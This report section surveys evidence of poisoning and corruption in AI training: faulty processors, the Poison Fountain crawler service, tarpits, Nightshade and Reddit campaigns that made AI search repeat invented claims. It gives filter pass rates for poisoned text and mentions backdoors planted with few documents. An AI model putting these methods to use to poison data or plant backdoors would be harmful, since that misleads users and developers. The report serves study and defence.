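In most of the experiments so far, the researchers supplied the false information themselves. Reports from deployed systems show that defective processors disturb large training runs every week or two, and that activists and at least one journalist have made AI search tools repeat invented claims. There is much less public evidence that outsiders have damaged a commercial model by poisoning its training data.

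### Processors that silently compute wrong results

A processor with a slight defect can return a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two operators. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to such errors, or one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six were less than 1.5% of its unplanned interruptions in that period, but both companies could count only the errors they noticed.

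Ma and colleagues studied the errors directly on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they failed its tests. They trained the same model simultaneously on a faulty machine and a healthy one, using software that fixed the order of every calculation so that two healthy machines would produce identical numbers. Any difference therefore came from the faulty hardware.

The provider had found the faulty machines in a similar way. When it installs a machine, it runs stress tests and a short training run whose correct results it knows. It tests the machine again whenever a customer returns it. Some of the 15 faulty machines had passed at first and failed only after being used for training. A large training run can occupy a machine for months, so a new defect may corrupt results for a long time before the next test.

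### Mostly like noise

The share of wrong values in one part of the calculation ranged from fewer than one in 100 million on several machines to about 2.9% on the worst. A few values were off by a factor of more than a trillion. Even so, the error in the whole gradient was at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's length. If one worker in 1,000 had an error of that size, the plain average of all the workers' gradients would be off by about 0.005%.

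The training loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to that on the healthy ones, although the models' parameters slowly drifted apart. On most machines, the drift was about equally fast regardless of how often they made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only push training onto a different path, after which the shape of the loss surface drives the models apart. Shuffling the training data has a similar effect. Reordering the data when fine-tuning a model on a healthy machine changed its answers to 6.7% of the questions in one test. Models from most of the faulty machines differed from the healthy machine's model by no more than that.

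In these respects the faults resemble random noise much more than lies. Nothing steers them in a harmful direction or keeps them inside the range of honest values. Unlike random noise, however, they don't come from a fixed distribution. One machine computed correctly for 450 steps before its model began to drift. Another made errors in every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but very few when they compared them after every part of the calculation. The extra comparisons left the processors less busy, which probably suppressed the fault.

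Accidental faults can ruin a model. During fine-tuning on one set of questions, the loss jumped on three machines. Training recovered on two of them, but on the third the jump came near the end, and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly.

### Repeating the calculation

Ma and colleagues first tried to detect the errors with checksums on the matrix multiplications, but this was unreliable. They recommend adding a spare worker that repeats one worker's calculation at each step, taking the workers in turn, and compares the two gradients. According to their paper, Google used a similar scanner on standby machines when it trained Gemini. With 1,000 workers, one spare would check each one only once every 1,000 steps, so it could miss an intermittent fault.

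This is a less resource-intensive form of the replication that Blanchard and colleagues considered too wasteful for training. It would not detect a worker with poisoned data, since the spare would compute the same gradient from the same false examples.

Other detectors look for symptoms of a fault and repeat only suspicious steps. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that repeating the latest step limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Small faults are harder to catch. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 86% of artificial faults that altered 100,000 values in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, but only 43% of those that altered ten. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps across two models.

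### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that supplies false training data to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The project's members write on its website that AI is a threat to humanity and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported the launch in January. An unnamed insider told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies.

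Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to the service, which generates a new text or piece of code each time. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of these responses in August and checked 322 by hand. They found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 68% of those they checked, and no errors in the rest.

The researchers also ran the output through the filters that developers used to build several public datasets. For text, the results depended on the dataset:

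| Text | Passes FineWeb filters | Passes C4 filters | Passes DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The unfiltered pages did badly partly because only 28% of them were in English. Most of the false texts imitate technical documentation, and a rule against text with too many numbers and symbols removed more of them than any other rule did. It removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. None of the filters checks whether a text is true.

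The filters of StarCoder2, a project that trains models to write programs, passed 93.6% of false code and 95.0% of ordinary code from the software-sharing site GitHub. However, StarCoder2 takes its code from such sites rather than from web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would have to be uploaded there first. A separate tool, Slopinator, already automates the uploading.

Zhang and colleagues then searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the site of the service's developer. It held no pages from the one independent website they could check. The true number could be higher, because they could search only disclosed addresses, and AI companies do not publish what their crawlers collect. The service is designed not to repeat texts, so AI developers cannot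 find its output by searching for known copies.

The effect of Poison Fountain's output on models is unknown, since Zhang and colleagues did not train any on it. Fourteen documents are far fewer than the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Those 250 also all taught the model the same behaviour, whereas Poison Fountain's errors differ from document to document. Although these errors are deliberate, they may affect a model more as random errors would.

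### Crawler traps and altered images

Some website owners use *tarpits*, which lead a crawler through an endless maze of generated pages. Their main purpose is to waste the crawler's time, but the meaningless text can also end up in training data. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes. Zhang and colleagues also found one Nepenthes page from 2025 in FineWeb, a released training dataset, after scanning 443 million documents. One page among so many is unlikely to affect a model, but it shows that tarpit text can get from a crawl into a released dataset.

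The format of a tarpit's nonsense text largely determines whether it passes the filters used to build the FineWeb dataset. When researchers rebuilt one website's tarpit with their own nonsense text, 91.9% of its pages passed. Without a full stop at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% did.

Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures almost invisibly so that image generators learn wrong associations from them. In its developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt an image generator's response to a chosen prompt. Later studies found that this kind of protection weakens when a developer adapts the training or enlarges the pictures. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release, which shows that many artists wanted to resist the use of their work for training, but not whether any commercial model learned false associations.

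### False claims in AI search

Poisoning has produced visible effects much faster when it targeted live search. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary displayed the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance bit him. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traced the claim to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to repeat. According to Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, the group's members wanted to draw attention to problems with AI.

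DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected the answer, as AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August. Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against the group because the group's posts are clearly satire.

The posts almost certainly reached the summary through live search. One post dated Trump's death to 7 June, and Dellinger's report appeared on 25 June. DuckDuckGo uses existing models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and these companies are very unlikely to have retrained their models on the posts in less than three weeks. Nobody has shown that the false story later entered a model's training data.

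A journalist working alone demonstrated the same weakness. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on a web page of invented claims about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs. Less than a day later, Google's Gemini app repeated the claims. That is too soon for the page to have been used in training, which suggests that the app found it through live search, despite the post's title.

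Few honest pages state that a living president has not died of rabies, and none discuss hot-dog-eating reporters, so a search for either story returns mostly false pages. Similarly, a rare trigger phrase in training data occurs mostly in poisoned documents. RobustRAG and similar defences would not help, because they need several honest passages that contain the answer.

Companies use the same method to sell products. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide sellers had flooded a Reddit group about biohacking with posts meant to influence chatbots. Reddit is attractive for this because it is one of the sources that chatbots cite most often, according to company executives and outside studies cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that its improved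 detection had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. It is much harder to measure how many chatbot answers the remaining posts change, or how many people buy something as a result.

Such posts could also enter training data. Paid advertisements on web pages probably could not, because Graf and colleagues found that the plain text crawlers extract does not include ad content.

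### Manipulated feedback

Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks Against Machine Learning* (2018) that spammers regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the search incidents, these attacks targeted training, because the filter learns from user reports. The false reports are well documented, but how much spam got through as a result is not public.

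In the best-known case, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Tay produced some of the messages by repeating what users told it to repeat, which required no learning. The public record does not establish how much of the rest came from learning.

### What federated services do

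Most of the robust aggregation rules in the research literature are not known to be used at large scale. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) treat the plain average as the usual rule in production. Google's phone keyboard has since moved to a slightly different rule. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training in which the server limits the length of each phone's update and adds random noise to the result.

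Google limits the length of each phone's update for privacy, to hide what any one person typed. This limit is also a form of norm bounding, so it gives the service some protection against phones that send false updates. It does not show how often phones send them, and other companies may combine updates differently.

### Training on strangers' computers

Projects that train language models on the computers of volunteers or paid strangers cannot assume that participants are honest, especially the paid ones. Two projects from 2025 check individual contributions instead of relying on a robust average.

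*INTELLECT-2* (2025), by the company Prime Intellect, describes the training of a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Strangers' computers only generate answers to practice problems, and trusted machines compute the gradients from them. With each answer, contributors send a compact record of the model's internal values from when it wrote the answer. A checker runs the finished answer through the model, which is faster than writing it, and compares the values. It allows small differences because processors round differently. If a contributor secretly uses a smaller model, the values don't match and the project rejects the work.

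*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that accepts gradients from strangers. Gauntlet measures the model's loss before and after applying a participant's update and pays more for updates that reduce it. It also tests whether the update helps more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, as it should if the participant trained on the assigned data.

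These checks address the most likely form of cheating, which is claiming payment without doing the computation. They offer less protection against sabotage, because an update can lower the loss on ordinary text and still contain a backdoor. The check in INTELLECT-2 can confirm that the right model generated an answer, but not that the problem or the scoring was sound.

### What practitioners report

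Surveys show that companies worry about poisoning but give little evidence of how often it happens. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. The organisations named poisoning more often than any other attack when asked which would harm them most, and the researchers suggest that the publicity around Tay may be one reason. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. The sample was small, and the interviews predate today's language models.

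In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the assumptions in attack research with the answers of 271 practitioners and found that researchers often give attackers more access than is common in practice. This supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' objection to simulations with unrealistic attackers, but practitioners who have never detected an attack cannot report how much access the attacker had.

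### Attacks that nobody reports

The provider in Ma and colleagues' study could identify faulty processors because it knew the correct result of a calculation. A developer usually has no correct version of a model to compare with a poisoned one. The publicly known cases are therefore those in which the model's output is recognisably false to anyone, such as a claim that a president died of rabies. A chatbot that slightly favours one brand of car would attract no attention, and a backdoor would remain hidden until someone used its trigger. Companies that discover an attack may also prefer not to disclose it.

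The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. If each successful attack had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of ten successful attacks was known.

The lack of reported attacks also does not show that attacks are going undetected. Poisoning can be cheap, and Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that buying expired web addresses for about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of a large image dataset. But an attacker who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can often achieve this through live search within a day. Poisoning the training data requires getting past the filters and waiting for a new model, without knowing in advance whether it will work. Many attackers may have chosen the easier method.
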